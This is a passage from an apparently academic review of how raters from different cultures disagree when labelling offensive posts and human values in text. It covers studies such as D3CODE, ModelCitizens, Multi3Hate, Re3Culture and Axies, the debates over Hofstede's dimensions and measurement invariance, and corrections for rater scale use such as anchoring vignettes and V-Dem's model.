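To find out why countries disagreed, two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 disputed posts and assigned likely reasons. They attributed 44.3% to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by personal bias, which they inferred from a post's subject, such as politics or COVID-19. They didn't ask the raters, so their figures are weaker evidence of what the raters were thinking than of what the disputed posts were like. They also coded only disputed posts, so we don't know whether the undisputed ones were less sarcastic.

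### Eight regions and a moral questionnaire

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) covered far more countries. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions, with more than 500 per region and quotas for age and gender. All said they read and wrote English well. Each person scored 40 online comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale, and at least three people from every region scored each of the 4,554 comments.

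The comments all came from two existing English-language collections. People from every region judged the same texts, but the study didn't collect texts from each region, so it can't show whether raters judge posts from their own region differently.

Raters could choose "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose it for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and in the Sinosphere, which includes China and Vietnam. Americans are very unlikely to have understood English comments less well than people in Vietnam did. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, or more likely to notice that they had missed something. Raters who don't notice a misunderstanding, such as those who take a sarcastic comment literally, have no reason to choose this option.

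Comparing such rates between groups is therefore risky. It is safer to compare one group's rates for different kinds of post, as in the CREHate table, because a group's general reluctance to admit confusion affects all of its answers.

Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion. Davani and colleagues took the majority label from each region and measured how much these labels varied. The average spread was 0.47 for these comments. It was lower, at 0.41, even for comments the team had picked because earlier raters tended to disagree about them, and 0.31 for comments picked for their moral language.

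One of the most divisive comments asked whether growing American support for things like abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian region found it offensive, and most raters in the other four regions didn't. North America and Western Europe were on opposite sides, so the split wasn't between the West and everyone else. A rater in Chicago and one in Cairo might also have called the comment offensive for opposite reasons, one objecting to the condemnation of same-sex marriage and the other to any suggestion that God's law could change.

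### How much depends on the country

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compares regional averages from the same ratings. Raters in Arab countries gave the highest scores, averaging 1.19, and those in Oceania and the Sinosphere gave the lowest, at 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, but with this many ratings even small differences are statistically significant. The largest gap was 0.39 points on a five-point scale.

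Differences between individual raters accounted for 39.5% of the variation in scores, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. A few of a person's earlier scores would therefore be much more useful than their country for predicting how they will score another comment.

The agreement figures in *D3CODE* support this. Chance-corrected agreement among raters from the same region was only 0.09 to 0.14, and their agreement with raters from other regions was about 0.10. Raters in the Sinosphere agreed with outsiders as much as with each other. The contrast was greatest in Sub-Saharan Africa, where agreement within the region was 1.36 times as high as agreement with outsiders.

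Davani and colleagues thought moral values might explain why individuals' ratings differ so much. Every rater filled in a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Two of these, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation), statistically explained part of the differences between regions. People who scored a point higher on Care than their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for Purity.

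These effects are small. Two people from the same country at opposite ends of the Care scale, four points apart, would differ by about 0.56 points in their offensiveness scores. Most of the variation between individuals must come from something else. Some of it may come from how severely people rate, since one person may call a post "slightly offensive" when another who finds it equally offensive calls it "very offensive".

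Severity might produce part of the link with Care, because a person who tends to circle high numbers would do so both when answering the questionnaire and when rating the comments. But that habit should have linked all six moral concerns to the offensiveness scores, and only Care and Purity explained any of the regional differences.

The average level of Care in a rater's country had no statistically significant effect, and Davani and colleagues conclude that individual values matter more than national ones. But the estimated effect of the national average was larger than the individual effect, at 0.27 points, and with only 21 countries, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

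Giving raters a definition didn't remove the regional differences. Half of them read that extremely offensive language means profanity or strongly impolite language meant to insult someone. The statistic for differences between regions was 15.2 in this half and 19.0 in the half without a definition, both significant. Even with the definition, raters still had to decide for themselves what counts as strongly impolite.

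China had the lowest scores of any country, below 0.6 on average. More than two thirds of the Chinese raters were between 30 and 50 years old, a larger share than anywhere else, so their low scores may be due as much to who signed up as to the country. The main results held when the researchers left China out.

### Outsiders who differ in both directions

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found that whether outsiders score a post too high or too low depends on whom it is about, so developers can't correct the scores by adjusting them all in the same direction. Three insiders and three outsiders rated each of 6,822 posts for how toxic it would be to one of eight groups. An insider here is someone who belongs to the group the post is about, not to the culture that produced it. Insiders also have a better claim to know the answer, because the question was about harm to their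 own group.

Outsiders rated posts about Asians as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated posts about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did. For posts about Muslims, Latinos and Mexicans, outsiders missed harm that insiders saw about as often as they saw harm that insiders didn't.

Suppose a developer notices that outsiders score posts about women half a point too high, and subtracts half a point from all their scores. Posts about Asians, which outsiders already scored too low, would end up even further from the insiders' scores. Rater error that varies with the group a post is about is a form of differential rater functioning, and severity models that estimate one constant for each rater would not correct it. The developer could correct the scores for each group separately, but would need insiders from every group to work out the corrections.

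The two sets of raters judged 27.5% of posts differently. Some of that difference is chance, because alpha was only 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the group. Insiders also disagree among themselves, for instance about reclaimed slurs, the subject of *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026).

The difference between insiders' and outsiders' labels has a modest effect on the accuracy of models trained on them. Suvarna and colleagues trained three copies of a small Llama model and tested them against insiders' labels on 669 posts. The copy trained on insiders' labels was right 75.2% of the time, the one trained on outsiders' labels 72.3%, and the one trained on a majority vote of both 74.9%. The gap between the first two is about 19 posts, which could be due to chance.

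All the raters lived in the United States, so the study concerns groups within one country. A language model wrote the posts, and insiders may react differently to an insult written by a person.

### Three reasons for the same label

Raters may label a post differently from home readers because they don't understand it, because they understand it but apply another norm, or because they use the scale differently. In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) showed 300 memes to raters in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China, each in the raters' own language. Only the German raters judged the meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" to be hate speech, a difference that any of these reasons could explain. Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints on New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and an argument about Germany's refugee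 policy followed.

Three raters could tick "not hate speech" for this meme for different reasons. A rater in Mexico who has never heard of these events may see a harmless joke about a party. A rater in India may know about them and see that the joke is aimed at refugees, but think that jokes about the news are acceptable. A rater in the United States may find the meme as hostile as the Germans do but reserve "hate speech" for threats.

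A developer needs to respond to each of them differently. The Mexican rater needs a sentence of background. The American rater needs examples of posts that do and don't count as offensive, or the developer can correct the ratings statistically. The Indian rater has made no mistake, and overruling that judgement means choosing one country's norm over another's.

Of the studies here, Bui and colleagues come closest to showing whether raters disagreed because some misunderstood a meme or because they had different norms, since they asked people who knew both cultures. American and Indian raters agreed on only 67% of the memes, the lowest figure for any two countries. They showed the disputed memes to seven people who spoke Hindi and English, had been born in one country and lived in the other, and asked them to explain the disagreement.

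In 53.6% of cases, their explanations concerned social norms or sensitivity about minorities. In another 31%, they concerned historical or political context, or a stereotype that doesn't exist in the other country. These cases seem to be more about missing knowledge. Translation errors accounted for 5.2%, and the remaining 10.3% were ambiguous.

By this count, different norms caused more of the disagreement than misunderstanding did. But the seven people were explaining other people's labels, and they could easily have thought of a cultural reason for a disagreement that arose by chance. Randomly formed groups of raters disagreed on about 21% of the memes, so chance probably played a larger part than 10.3% suggests.

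The explanations also had no category for using the scale differently, but the labels give some evidence about this. Indian raters called 60% of the memes hate speech and Americans 51%. Given the 67% agreement, Indians alone objected to about 21% of the memes and Americans alone to about 12%. If Indians simply had a lower threshold, they would have objected to everything that Americans objected to, apart from random error. A lower threshold may explain part of the gap, but it can't easily explain why Americans objected to so many memes that Indians accepted.

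Raters within a single dataset show clearer signs of different thresholds. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of posts that raters labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on 67.9% of the test posts labelled offensive, 50.5% of those labelled hate speech and 35.5% of those labelled normal. We would expect this pattern if people see the same hostility but have different thresholds for calling it hate speech. The pattern isn't conclusive, because "offensive" is the middle category and raters who disagree with it can choose the category on either side.

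The other studies test only parts of the problem. Suvarna and colleagues added a machine-written conversation around some posts. This should have brought outsiders closer to insiders if outsiders merely lacked context, but it did so only for posts about Asians and Black people, and disagreement increased for the other six groups. *D3CODE* gave half of its raters a definition of "offensive", which partly tested whether people understood the word differently. Most of the regional difference remained.

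A short follow-up could separate the three explanations for the Cologne meme. Researchers could first ask raters what it refers to, then tell them about New Year's Eve 2015 and let them change their answer. Those who switched to "hate speech" had not known the background. The rest could say whether the meme is more or less hateful than each of several others. Raters who ranked it about where the German raters did probably had a higher threshold for hate speech, while those who ranked it well below that were probably applying a different norm.

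## Whether one list of values fits every culture

Raters can only choose labels that are on their list. Someone labelling the argument about Mei with the 54 values of Webis-ArgValues-22 can choose "be honoring elders" or "be loving", but there is no option called gratitude. If the writer had gratitude in mind, even a Chinese rater who recognizes this has to pick the nearest label, so recruiting more Chinese raters won't help.

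### Berry's three steps and the case for a common list

Berry wanted to reconcile the close study of one society in its own terms with the comparison of many. Researchers begin with an imposed etic, using their own categories because they have no others at the start. They then study the second culture emically, setting those categories aside to learn which distinctions people there make. Finally, they compare the two sets of categories and keep whatever the cultures share as the derived etic.

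An American team might start by labelling Chinese arguments about ageing parents as "conformity". By reading Chinese writing on the subject, the team would learn to distinguish gratitude from deference to rank. It might then keep "looking after parents out of affection" as a category for both countries, because Americans give that reason too, but drop deference to rank if American writers seldom appeal to it.

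The derived list leaves out values that only one culture emphasises, and it probably gets shorter with every culture that researchers add. Raters who use it will draw fewer false comparisons, but they will find no suitable value for some arguments.

Universalists reply that nobody can compare cultures without a common list. If Chinese raters used a Chinese list and American raters an American one, their labels couldn't show whether Chinese arguments appeal to tradition more often. Even critics who say a list distorts Chinese values need some shared terms to describe the distortion. According to Triandis (2001), in *Cross-cultural Psychology*, researchers in the field assume the psychic unity of humankind, meaning that minds work in basically the same way everywhere. But they look for culture-specific findings as well as universal ones, and they insist on equivalent measurement in each culture.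 Universalists and Berry therefore disagree less about the goal than about how much local work has to come first.

A universalist can also blame some mislabelled texts on the rater rather than the list. Scharfbillig and colleagues treat values as universal but the actions that express them as local. For example, people in many countries care about the environment, but Brazilians associate this with saving water and the British with recycling. A British rater who doesn't know this might label a text about a Brazilian turning off the tap as thrift, even though the list includes care for the environment.

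### A Chinese questionnaire in 23 countries

In the 1980s psychologists tested how much researchers' findings depend on whose list of values they start from. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social scientist, had analysed more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM employees in 40 countries and found four dimensions on which national cultures differ: power distance (how far people accept inequality of power), uncertainty avoidance, individualism and masculinity. Michael Bond, a psychologist in Hong Kong, then analysed how students in nine countries answered a different questionnaire. He also found four dimensions, and each correlated with one of Hofstede's.

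Hofstede (2019) recalls that the two men wondered whether their results matched because both had Western minds, which would mean the match was not independent confirmation. The same doubt arises when two raters from the same culture agree.

Bond and some Chinese colleagues therefore wrote a Chinese Value Survey, and local researchers gave it to students in 23 countries. The team published the results in 1987 under the name Chinese Culture Connection. The country averages again produced four dimensions, and three of them correlated with power distance, individualism and masculinity. None corresponded to uncertainty avoidance. The fourth was new, and Bond called it Confucian Work Dynamics. It roughly contrasts thrift and perseverance for the sake of the future with concern for the past and present.

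According to Hofstede, each questionnaire lacked the questions needed to find the other's extra dimension. He considers the two dimensions equally important for understanding how the countries differ. The new dimension correlated with economic growth over the previous decade, whereas Hofstede's own had correlated only with how rich countries already were. He added it to his model as "long-term orientation", and his colleague Michael Minkov later used questions from another survey to estimate it for more than 90 countries.

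Three dimensions appeared whichever culture supplied the questions, which gives universalists some support. The overlap is impressive, but the tests weren't fully independent. Bond was a Westerner, and he analysed country averages, as Hofstede had, at Hofstede's suggestion. With only 23 countries, a few fast-growing economies could also account for much of a correlation with growth.

The result is also a problem for a strict version of Berry's last step, because keeping only what both questionnaires found would have meant dropping uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation. Hofstede kept both, and long-term orientation, which came from the Chinese questionnaire, proved useful for describing countries far from China. Researchers may first notice a value in one culture because people there talk about it more, even if people elsewhere hold it too.

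Such an omission is worrying because it is hard for raters to detect. Suppose a team labels editorials from these countries with a list based on Hofstede's original four dimensions. A writer in Taipei urges families to save for their grandchildren, and the raters tick "security" or nothing at all. They may agree perfectly, and a second team using the same list would get the same result. The published table would not record long-term orientation in any country.

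Vinken, in a white paper on East Asian values surveys, quotes Hofstede's warning about the opposite mistake, that researchers may include issues that matter to them but not to the people answering. An unnecessary label is harmful because a conscientious rater who sees "have freedom of thought" on every page will probably find some arguments to use it on.

A list from China can also fit other countries badly. Montag, Ko and Sindermann (2022) gave the Chinese Value Survey to 813 people in German, 404 in English and 331 in Taiwan. None of the factor models they tried fitted well. A shortened version with 29 items and two factors was an improvement, but they still considered it not optimal. This doesn't contradict the 1987 result, which was based on country averages, because they looked at differences between individuals. But anyone who used the survey's categories to label German newspapers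 would be imposing an etic too, this time a Chinese one on a Western country.

### How well the usual lists pass invariance tests

Most datasets of values in text use Schwartz's categories, partly because they have the best record. Scharfbillig and colleagues point to hundreds of samples from more than 80 countries, and to evidence that the 19 refined values mean similar things across cultures. They cite a 2022 study in which Schwartz and Jan Cieciuch tested the revised questionnaire in 49 cultural groups. Nearly all of the values reached metric invariance, as is usual for this list. Comparing averages also requires scalar invariance, which usually fails when researchers compare many countries, so a higher average score is weak evidence that Poles value tradition more than Peruvians do.

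The other common list comes from moral foundations theory, which describes the moral intuitions people feel when they think someone has violated a principle such as care, fairness or loyalty. Davani and colleagues took the six moral concerns in their study of offensive comments from this theory. Scharfbillig and colleagues say the evidence that the theory generalises across cultures is more mixed.

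But in all these tests, people describe themselves. Even if Chinese and American respondents understand a survey question about tradition the same way, an American rater might still miss an appeal to tradition in a Chinese editorial. A list that has done well in surveys is a sensible starting point for labelling, but it still needs a test in which raters from both cultures label the same texts.

Kiesel and colleagues' list also shows that a well-tested theory may not cover everything people argue about. They took most of their 54 labels from survey items for the 19 refined values, but added a category for objectivity, which isn't one of the 19. Being logical apparently comes up more often as a value in debates than in psychologists' questionnaires.

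### The dispute over emancipative values

Some researchers think invariance tests are the wrong standard for values. The debate has mainly been about emancipative values, an index of how much people want freedom of choice and equal opportunities. The political scientist Christian Welzel calculates the index from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll.

Alemán and Woods (2015) tested a closely related index, self-expression values, and argued against comparing countries on it. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) describes trying a similar test earlier with Hermann Dülmer. The structure of the answers differed so much between countries that their statistical models never reached a solution.

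Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who founded the survey, replied that such tests measure the wrong thing. In a response that Rudnev published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complains that scholars reject an index for lacking internal coherence even when it has strong "external linkages" with the things it should predict. He argues that if countries with higher emancipative scores are also more democratic, as his theory predicts, the scores must be measuring something real.

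Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that much of the failure comes from the arithmetic of closed-ended scales, where answers can't go below the lowest option or above the highest. When a country's average is close to an end of the scale on one question but not on another, this limits how strongly the answers to the two questions can correlate.

A simplified case with yes-or-no questions shows how large the effect can be. If a share p of people say yes to one question and a larger or equal share q say yes to another, the highest possible correlation between the answers is

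r(max) = √[p(1 − q) / q(1 − p)]

Suppose that in one country half the population accepts abortion and half accepts divorce. The correlation between the two answers can then be as high as 1. In a second country, half accepts divorce but only 5% accepts abortion. Even if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce, the correlation can't exceed √[(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.95)], or about 0.23. An invariance test based on these correlations could fail even if people in both countries understood the questions the same way.

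Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reject both arguments in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They argue that strong correlations can be recovered even when averages lie near the end of a scale. Some statistical models treat a yes as a sign that an underlying attitude has passed a threshold, and these models can estimate how strongly the attitudes are related. In the second country, such a model would find an almost perfect relationship.

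They also object to validating an index by its correlations with other variables. A researcher who says that emancipative scores rise with democracy across countries must already assume that a score of 0.6 means the same thing in Sweden and Pakistan, which is the point in dispute.

Researchers also disagree about how the index relates to its parts. The measurement equation used for the proverbs is reflective, meaning that an underlying value causes the scores, so they should rise and fall together. Welzel treats emancipative values as formative, meaning that the parts make up the index by definition, as income and education might make up an index of social status. These parts needn't correlate. Meuleman and colleagues think he gives too little theoretical reason for this approach, and that it leaves researchers with fewer ways to check whether the index is any good.

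Poortinga and co-authors, in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, take a position between the two. They agree that the standard test can mislead when the data violate its assumptions. But they argue that biased scores can still produce the expected correlations, based on simulations, earlier research on intelligence and response styles, and part of Welzel's own index.

In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) answered both groups of critics with a mathematical proof that differences in averages produce non-invariance on closed-ended scales. The proof supports their claim that failing an invariance test isn't enough to show that a questionnaire is culturally biased. But it doesn't rule out bias, because there could also be real differences in how people understand the questions.

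### What each side would ask of raters

In Meuleman and colleagues' view, a team comparing how often Chinese and American texts appeal to tradition should first show that its raters' labels work the same way for both. ValuesML's nested design would make this requirement hard to meet.

Welzel would more likely ask whether the labels predict what they should. ValuesML does better on that test, since its labels for conservative and green manifestos were as expected.

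Welzel's arithmetic matters to anyone who tests labels for invariance, because most values are rare in most texts. The American raters of Webis-ArgValues-22 marked respect for elders in 1.2% of American arguments. If 20% of another country's arguments mentioned elders, the label would probably correlate differently with other labels there, even if every rater had read every text correctly.

But raters' stereotypes can also produce the correlations that Welzel would treat as evidence of good labels. Suppose American raters expect people in poorer countries to value obedience, and tick it too often when they label texts from those countries. Obedience scores would then fall as national income rises, as Welzel's theory of modernisation predicts, and the researchers would mistake the stereotype for accurate labelling. Having people from those countries relabel a sample of the texts would expose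 the mistake, but another correlation with national statistics probably wouldn't.

Even if Welzel is right about countries, his defence may not help much with training a model. Country scores average thousands of answers, so the ranking of countries can be sensible even when many of the individual answers are poor. A model trained on the labels learns the raters' consistent mistakes, even if the country averages are sound.

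The distinction between reflective and formative measures also applies to labelling. A team might combine "be honoring elders" and "be loving" into a score for filial piety. If the score is reflective, meaning that both labels are signs of one underlying motive, the labels should often appear on the same texts, and researchers should worry if they do so in China but not in America. If the score is formative, meaning that filial piety is just the name for the sum, the labels can appear separately without a problem. The team should decide which it means before looking at the results, because otherwise it can explain away any pattern it finds.

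### Taking the values from the texts

The Axies method builds a list of values from what people write. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues tested it on 59,461 Dutch opinions about lifting COVID-19 restrictions in spring 2020 and 3,221 about energy policy in a municipality in Friesland.

The three people in a group first work separately, each reading one opinion at a time and writing down any value behind it, with some keywords. So that nobody has to read all 59,461 opinions, a program picks the next one that differs most from the opinions the group has already seen and the values that person has already written down. Each person stops when new opinions no longer change their list, which took a little over an hour on average. The group then meets to merge its three lists, starting with the most similar pairs of values, and writes a short definition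 of each value that remains. The meetings took nearly two hours.

Liscio and colleagues had two groups do this independently. For COVID-19 they produced the following lists, shown here with Schwartz's.

| List | Values |
|---|---|
| Axies, group 1 | Well-being, safety, economic prosperity, being social, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, autonomy, care, control |
| Axies, group 2 | Mental health, safety and health, economic security, acceptance of misbehaviour, pleasure, conformity, equality, belonging to a group, autonomy |
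| Schwartz | Tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence |

The two groups' lists overlap a good deal but are not identical. When lay raters later applied both lists to the same opinions, they assigned every value on one list to at least some of the same opinions as a value on the other.

These raters were 72 online workers. Each used one list to label a share of 100 opinions on one of the topics, and three people labelled each opinion with each list. They applied the Axies values more often than Schwartz's and agreed more on them, although agreement was low overall for every list. Agreement on Schwartz's values was poor on average, and only two reached a fair level. Many Axies values reached a fair level, and a few reached a substantial one.

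Clarity doesn't explain this result, because raters found the Axies values for COVID-19 about as clear as Schwartz's and those for energy less clear. They were especially puzzled by "distrust", which the group had defined as the view that governments and large companies shouldn't solve citizens' problems for them.

Raters may have applied more labels to the energy opinions because the energy lists were longer, with 13 and 14 values against Schwartz's ten. That can't explain the COVID-19 result, where the lists were about equally long. A more likely explanation is that the Axies values are closer to what people wrote. A rater who reads that the economy must keep going can immediately tick "economic prosperity", but with Schwartz's list has to decide whether that counts as security, achievement or power.

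This closeness lets a rater tick "economic prosperity" because the text mentions the economy, without working out why the writer cares about it. Part of the higher agreement may come from raters spotting a topic instead of inferring a value. Part may also be statistical, since chance-corrected agreement tends to be lower for rare labels and raters used Schwartz's labels less. A tailored list still seems worth trying. Scharfbillig and colleagues report that hiring experts instead raises alpha by only about 0.10, although they think experts' labels also follow the theory more faithfully.

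Axies takes its categories from the texts but doesn't guarantee that members of the culture choose them. The six people who built the lists were highly educated researchers between 20 and 35 living in the Netherlands. Some weren't fluent in Dutch, so all six worked from machine translations. An older Dutch person from outside academia might have grouped the same opinions quite differently.

Tailored lists also prevent the comparisons between cultures that universalists care about. Researchers can't tell whether people in Chengdu care more about "landscape preservation" than people in Friesland if the Chengdu list doesn't include it. Liscio and colleagues looked for links between the lists by checking which values raters had applied to the same opinions. Self-direction and universalism each matched several of the energy values, but most of the links were weak. Researchers could build local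 lists first and then group the values under broader headings, as Berry might have recommended, but they would have to show that the headings fit and accept that some local values don't belong under any of them.

### Letting participants add a missing value

Re3Culture, a dataset from October 2026, uses a prepared list of values that can be changed. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. It determined who belonged to a culture using several criteria together, including nationality, language, family background and how long someone had lived there.

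Participants choose a question they consider realistic, important in their culture and likely to get a different answer elsewhere. They see a list of values written for that question, pick those that matter, add any that are missing, and rank them. They then write an answer based on the ranking and describe a bad answer. A Chinese participant who chose Mei's dilemma could add "gratitude" to the list and rank it first.

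Raters do all this from two points of view, reporting separately what their community broadly expects today, even if they disagree, and what they themselves think. A Korean woman could say that her community expects the eldest child to come home, but that she would tell Mei to stay in Toronto. The five-country study of hate speech mixed the two by asking raters to consider how others in their country would see a post.

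The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. An average of personal views may miss what people expect of each other in public, while reports of what "people here" think can repeat stereotypes or lag behind changing opinions. The American students' predictions about gambles showed that even insiders' reports about their own community need checking. In nearly every culture, language models playing the part of community members came closer to the reported expectations than to the personal views, perhaps because people write more about public norms than about private doubts.

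The results also count against treating a culture as having a single set of values. On Schwartz's questionnaire, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 points on average, not much less than the 0.354 between cultures. The difference between cultures may partly reflect how people use the scale, but the difference within cultures is large enough to show that a panel of young people from Shanghai would not represent China well.

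Knowing someone's general values was little help in predicting which ones they would rank higher in a particular case. The researchers used each participant's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire to predict the order of pairs of values in that person's answers to concrete questions. They were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A language model first had to translate the participants' chosen values into Schwartz's ten categories, and its mistakes could have lowered the figure. Even so, a rater who knows that Chinese people score high on tradition in surveys has learned very little about why Mei's relative wants her to come home.

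Priorities also changed with the topic. Across the four cultures, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but far less in questions about personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). Mei's dilemma is about both her family and her own life, and a rater who classified it under the wrong topic might expect the wrong values.

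The written answers show why it is useful to ask people directly about their values. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean participant cared about accuracy, while the Chinese participant cared about public safety and social order. A rater who saw only their conclusions could not tell that their values differed.

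Inferring a writer's priorities from a full answer is also difficult. A language model judged 95.3% of the answers to be consistent with the values their writers had chosen. When the researchers secretly swapped the top two values, it still judged 84.5% to be consistent. Most answers therefore fit either order, so the text alone would often give both outsiders and insiders little evidence of a writer's priorities.

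But the freedom to add values comes late in the process. Before participants saw any questions, the researchers used a language model to screen the candidates. Among other things, each question had to involve values from at least one of four established frameworks, which were those of Schwartz, Hofstede and Inglehart, and that of GLOBE, a study of leadership. This screening could have removed a question that mattered to Koreans because of a value missing from all four, just as the first questionnaires left out long-term orientation.

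The values that participants wrote in are the best place to look for such gaps. Sorting them into Schwartz's ten categories makes the cultures comparable but hides anything the categories don't cover, so researchers could read the additions before sorting them. If Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean participants all kept adding the same value, it would be a good candidate for a shared list. If only Chinese participants added it, raters of Chinese texts would need a label for it that raters elsewhere might never use.

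## Correcting for raters who use scales differently: vignettes, shared items and Rasch models

Even with the right labels on their list, raters may differ in how much evidence of a value they need before they give a text a high score. Survey researchers have the same problem. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Life expectancy in Kerala is the highest of any Indian state, yet people there report the most illness. People in Bihar live much shorter lives with poor medical care, yet they report some of the lowest rates of illness. Americans report even more illness than Keralans, so anyone who took the answers at face value would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three.

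### Fictional people as a common yardstick

To correct for this, King and colleagues have everyone rate themselves and the same fictional people, who are described in short texts called anchoring vignettes. To measure political influence, they wrote five vignettes about people without clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and will probably win. Jane could vote for a party that has made the same promise, but it is certain to lose. Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

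Respondents rate how much say each person in the vignettes has in getting the government to address issues that interest that person, from 1 (no say at all) to 5 (unlimited say). They also answer the same question about themselves. The situation of Moses, one of the people in the vignettes, is the same for every respondent, so someone who gives him a 3 probably requires less say for a 3 than someone who gives him a 1.

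The simplest correction ignores the number that respondents chose for themselves and records only where it falls among their ratings of the vignettes. With three vignettes there are seven possible positions. A respondent gets a 1 for rating themselves below Moses, 2 for level with Moses, 3 for between Moses and Jane, 4 for level with Jane, and so on up to 7 for above Alison. Here are two invented respondents:

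| Respondent | Own say | Moses | Jane | Alison | Recoded say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Mexico | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| In China | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The Chinese respondent reports more say than the Mexican respondent, 3 against 2. But the Chinese respondent's 3 is no higher than the rating they give a man who can't vote, while the Mexican respondent's 2 equals the rating they give Jane. Recoding each self-rating relative to the respondent's own vignette ratings reverses the order, placing the Mexican respondent higher.

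King and colleagues found the same reversal in a 2002 survey of 430 people in two provinces of China and 551 people in three provinces of Mexico. The Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexicans did, but after the correction they had less. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses. The researchers had no independent measure of political influence, but they argue that the corrected order is the plausible one because Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

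They also built a statistical model that estimates where people in each country place the boundaries between answers. It needs vignette ratings from only some respondents, which makes surveys cheaper. After allowing for age, sex and education, China came out 0.67 standard deviations above Mexico without the vignettes and 0.36 below with them. Chinese respondents moved from "no say at all" to "little say" at a much lower level of influence than Mexicans did.

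### When the yardstick bends

The correction depends on two assumptions. Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees the same level of influence in a vignette, apart from random error. Response consistency means that people judge themselves and the fictional people by the same standard.

Suppose the Chinese respondent in the table assumes that Moses has a cousin in the local government. Moses then has more influence than the researchers intended, so having as much say as he does no longer means having little say. This would violate vignette equivalence, and the recoded 2 would be too low. King and colleagues found a similar problem when they considered describing a healthy person as someone who can run 20 kilometres. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would think of running that far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, and therefore less healthy than someone who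 could run only five.

Response consistency would fail if a modest respondent readily said that Moses had "some say" but wanted much stronger evidence before saying the same of themselves. The recoded 2 would again be too low, this time because the respondent held themselves to a stricter standard than Moses.

King and colleagues report that the estimated influence of the five fictional people came out in the expected order. This partly supports vignette equivalence, because it makes it less likely that respondents were thinking of quite different kinds of influence. But if Chinese respondents had imagined all five people as better connected than Mexican respondents did, the order would have been the same and the comparison between the countries would still be wrong.

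An eye test provided a better check. In surveys in China and Slovakia, people rated their own eyesight, and researchers tested a random half of them with a standard eye chart. The average Chinese respondent could see at 6 metres what a person with normal vision sees at 10.8 metres. The Slovak figure was 8.0 metres, so the Chinese respondents had considerably worse vision. The self-ratings showed no significant difference between the countries, but correcting them with the vignettes moved the estimate towards worse vision in China, as the eye test had found. The chart and the survey use different scales, so we can't tell whether the correction was the right size.

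People who label texts could use the same method if everyone rates a few anchor texts. Raters aren't judging themselves, so modesty is no longer a problem. Response consistency now requires them to apply the same standard to the anchors as to the other texts, and it fails if they are stricter with foreign texts.

Vignette equivalence is harder to achieve with values. The argument about Mei would be a poor anchor for conformity, because the two groups might see different amounts of conformity in it. An explicit statement, such as "children must obey their parents whatever they feel", is a safer anchor. But raters who agree about an explicit statement may still differ in how readily they infer obedience from an argument that never mentions it.

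### How V-Dem compares experts from different countries

The largest test of these ideas is probably the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), in which more than 5,000 experts have rated countries on matters such as fair elections and freedom from political killings. According to *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), the project aims for five experts per question in each country. At least three should be nationals or permanent residents, partly to avoid a Western bias.

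Most of these experts rate only one country, so V-Dem has the same nested design that made the ValuesML teams hard to compare. Experts may also interpret the answer options differently, so one might say a government "somewhat" respects freedom from political killings where another would say "mostly".

Many projects simply average such scores. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, warn that the average may be inaccurate because experts differ in both their knowledge and their use of the scale. V-Dem's model, which Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) explain in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, estimates both differences. Expert r chooses category k when

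τ(r, k−1) < z + e ≤ τ(r, k)

Here z is the country's true level, e is the expert's error, and each τ is a threshold, the point at which this expert moves up to the next category. Suppose a country's level is 1.2, and neither of its two experts makes an error. One moves from "somewhat" to "mostly" at 1.0 and the other at 1.5. The first answers "mostly" and the second "somewhat", although they see the country the same way. Two experts can also choose the same category while disagreeing about the country.

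The model also estimates the typical size of each expert's errors and gives more weight to experts whose errors seem small. An expert whose ratings hardly respond to differences between cases has almost no influence on the result.

### Why separate pools need a link

Suppose Irish raters give Irish articles an average of 2 for appeals to tradition, and Israeli raters give Israeli articles an average of 4. Treat each average as the level in the texts minus the raters' severity, so that stricter raters give lower scores. These invented explanations all fit:

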